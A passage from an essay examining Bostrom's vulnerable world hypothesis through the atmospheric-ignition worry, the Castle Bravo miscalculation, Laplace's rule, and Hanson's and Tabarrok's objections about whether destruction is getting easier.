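Bostrom's other main example is a real event. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and that the heat released might spread the reaction around the world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later recalled thinking it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk that. Further calculations convinced Teller and the others that it could not happen, and the first test, in July 1945, did not ignite the air.

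Scientists did much worse with Castle Bravo, the 1954 bomb test. They underestimated its yield by more than half, and it far exceeded their predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons. The lithium-7 they had ignored released more energy than the lithium-6 they were relying on. Bostrom says life on Earth would have ended in 1945 if the atmosphere had been flammable and this had been as easy to overlook.

Ord also doubts that the scientists managed the earlier risk well enough. He thinks they should have reduced the chance of a major error to below 1 percent. Yet they later made such an error in the Castle Bravo calculation, after working on it for much longer and with better knowledge of the reactions involved. Wartime secrecy had also prevented outside review of the earlier ignition calculation.

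However, the chance of burning the atmosphere would be lower than the 10 percent chance of a major error, because the air might not ignite even if the calculation were wrong. If the chance of ignition given a major error were 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be 1 in 10,000. Castle Bravo is good evidence that physicists make serious mistakes, but very weak evidence about whether nitrogen burns.

Fusion could spread through the air only if it released energy faster than the hot gas radiated it away, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Teller and two colleagues compared these rates in a 1946 report and found that the losses were always greater. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei and the electrical repulsion between them. They called for more work in the report because the experimental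 basis was so poor.

In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions and found that fusion was less likely than Teller's group had assumed, so the true safety margin was larger than the calculated one. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first test, without igniting the air.

Like the Castle Bravo calculation, the ignition report left out a reaction, in this case one in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of that carbon in the atmosphere, but the reaction posed no danger of setting the air on fire. The physicists were as fallible as Bostrom says, even though the atmosphere was not close to igniting.

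Bostrom imagines that careful calculations had shown a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. Even with that warning, the project's leaders might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Both this case and Castle Bravo are good reasons not to rely on people's caution if they come across a black ball, but they are not evidence that there are many black balls.

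### Knowing how inventions work

Physics settled the question about the atmosphere, which no count of safe inventions could have done. Harling acknowledged this limitation in *A toy model for technological existential risk*. His model doesn't use our knowledge of what each past technology was, or our rough sense of how hard it is for a technology to cause devastation. Sempere replied that it would be more interesting to study the possible routes to extinction and, for technologies that already exist, to look at close calls.

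Knowing why past inventions were safe should completely outweigh Laplace's rule for familiar inventions. But it reduces the risk from new inventions only if the same reason applies to them.

Tabarrok makes a similar point with an example from the writer Nassim Taleb. Each feeding makes a turkey more confident that humans are looking out for its interests, so it is most confident just before it is killed for Thanksgiving. Laplace's rule would have given the turkey more warning than this suggests. After 1,000 safe days, the rule gives only a 1 in 1,002 chance of dying the next day, but about a 50 percent chance of dying within the next 1,000 days. The turkey would still have learned far more from knowing why farmers feed turkeys.

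Tabarrok also argues that degrees of confidence are meaningless here, because one black ball would reduce our confidence in a safe urn to zero. This goes too far. A biopsy can overturn a doctor's belief that a lump is harmless, but until then it matters a great deal to the patient whether the doctor is 99 percent or 50 percent sure.

Tabarrok thinks that unless we empty the urn or draw a black ball, we can settle the question only with a theory that explains why technology is or is not dangerous. Tabarrok's illustration is that because energy is conserved, any technology powerful and cheap enough to destroy civilization could also build a much more resilient one. Tabarrok does not claim that this is true and says that nobody has confirmed any such theory. It also does not account for pathogens, which multiply using energy from the people they infect, so someone who releases one does not need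 to control much energy.

Suppose there might be a general barrier that makes every invention safe. Suppose also that, without it, humanity had a 50 percent chance of drawing no black ball so far, and has the same chance over an equal number of future draws. Someone who was 90 percent sure of the barrier before considering the record should now be 95 percent sure, and should put the risk of a black ball in those future draws at 2.6 percent. Someone who was 50 percent sure should now be 67 percent sure, and should put the risk at 17 percent. Both have seen the same record, but their forecasts differ because one was more confident in the barrier to begin with.

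We should be less confident that any such barrier covers inventions whose workings nobody yet understands. In 1930 someone could have argued from chemistry that no explosive would ever be vastly more powerful than the best ones available, and every explosive made by then would have supported the argument. Plutonium turned out to be about two million times as powerful, weight for weight, as the best of those explosives.

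### Whether destruction is getting easier

The atomic bomb was much less of a breakthrough in cost. Ord reports that, even excluding development costs, an additional plutonium bomb probably cost more than the equivalent amount of TNT. This matters for Type-1 vulnerabilities like easy nukes, which require destruction to be easy as well as powerful.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018) takes up that kind of danger in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about Bostrom's paper. He responds to a claim, then common in the technology world, that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs, computer hacking and other means. Hanson is skeptical, and had not yet seen anyone show such a trend in data for any of these harms. He does not discuss the urn or the clean record.

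In an addition to the post, Hanson quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than a lone person could 2,000 years ago. Hanson also quotes Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

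If that is right, it weakens the argument, at least for small groups, that later draws are more dangerous because technology becomes more powerful. It does not apply to wars between great powers or to environmental damage that builds up from many small acts. A reader of the post also objected that lethality per dollar may be the wrong measure, because thieves do not pay to build or maintain the weapons they steal.

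Hanson worries more broadly that "bad cases make bad law". If we base policy on extreme but unlikely scenarios, it may be very hard to weigh those that call for stronger government against those that call for weaker. Tabarrok gives an example that calls for weaker government. A world state powerful enough to police all invention might search the urn for black balls itself, because destructive weapons would help it stay in power.

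This is a reasonable objection to drawing policy from easy nukes, but the lack of a trend does not make such an invention impossible. Easy nukes would be a sudden break from the trend, so we could not predict them from earlier data. Bostrom also points out that two terrorist groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Some people already want to cause mass destruction, so our safety from them depends heavily on how hard it is to do.
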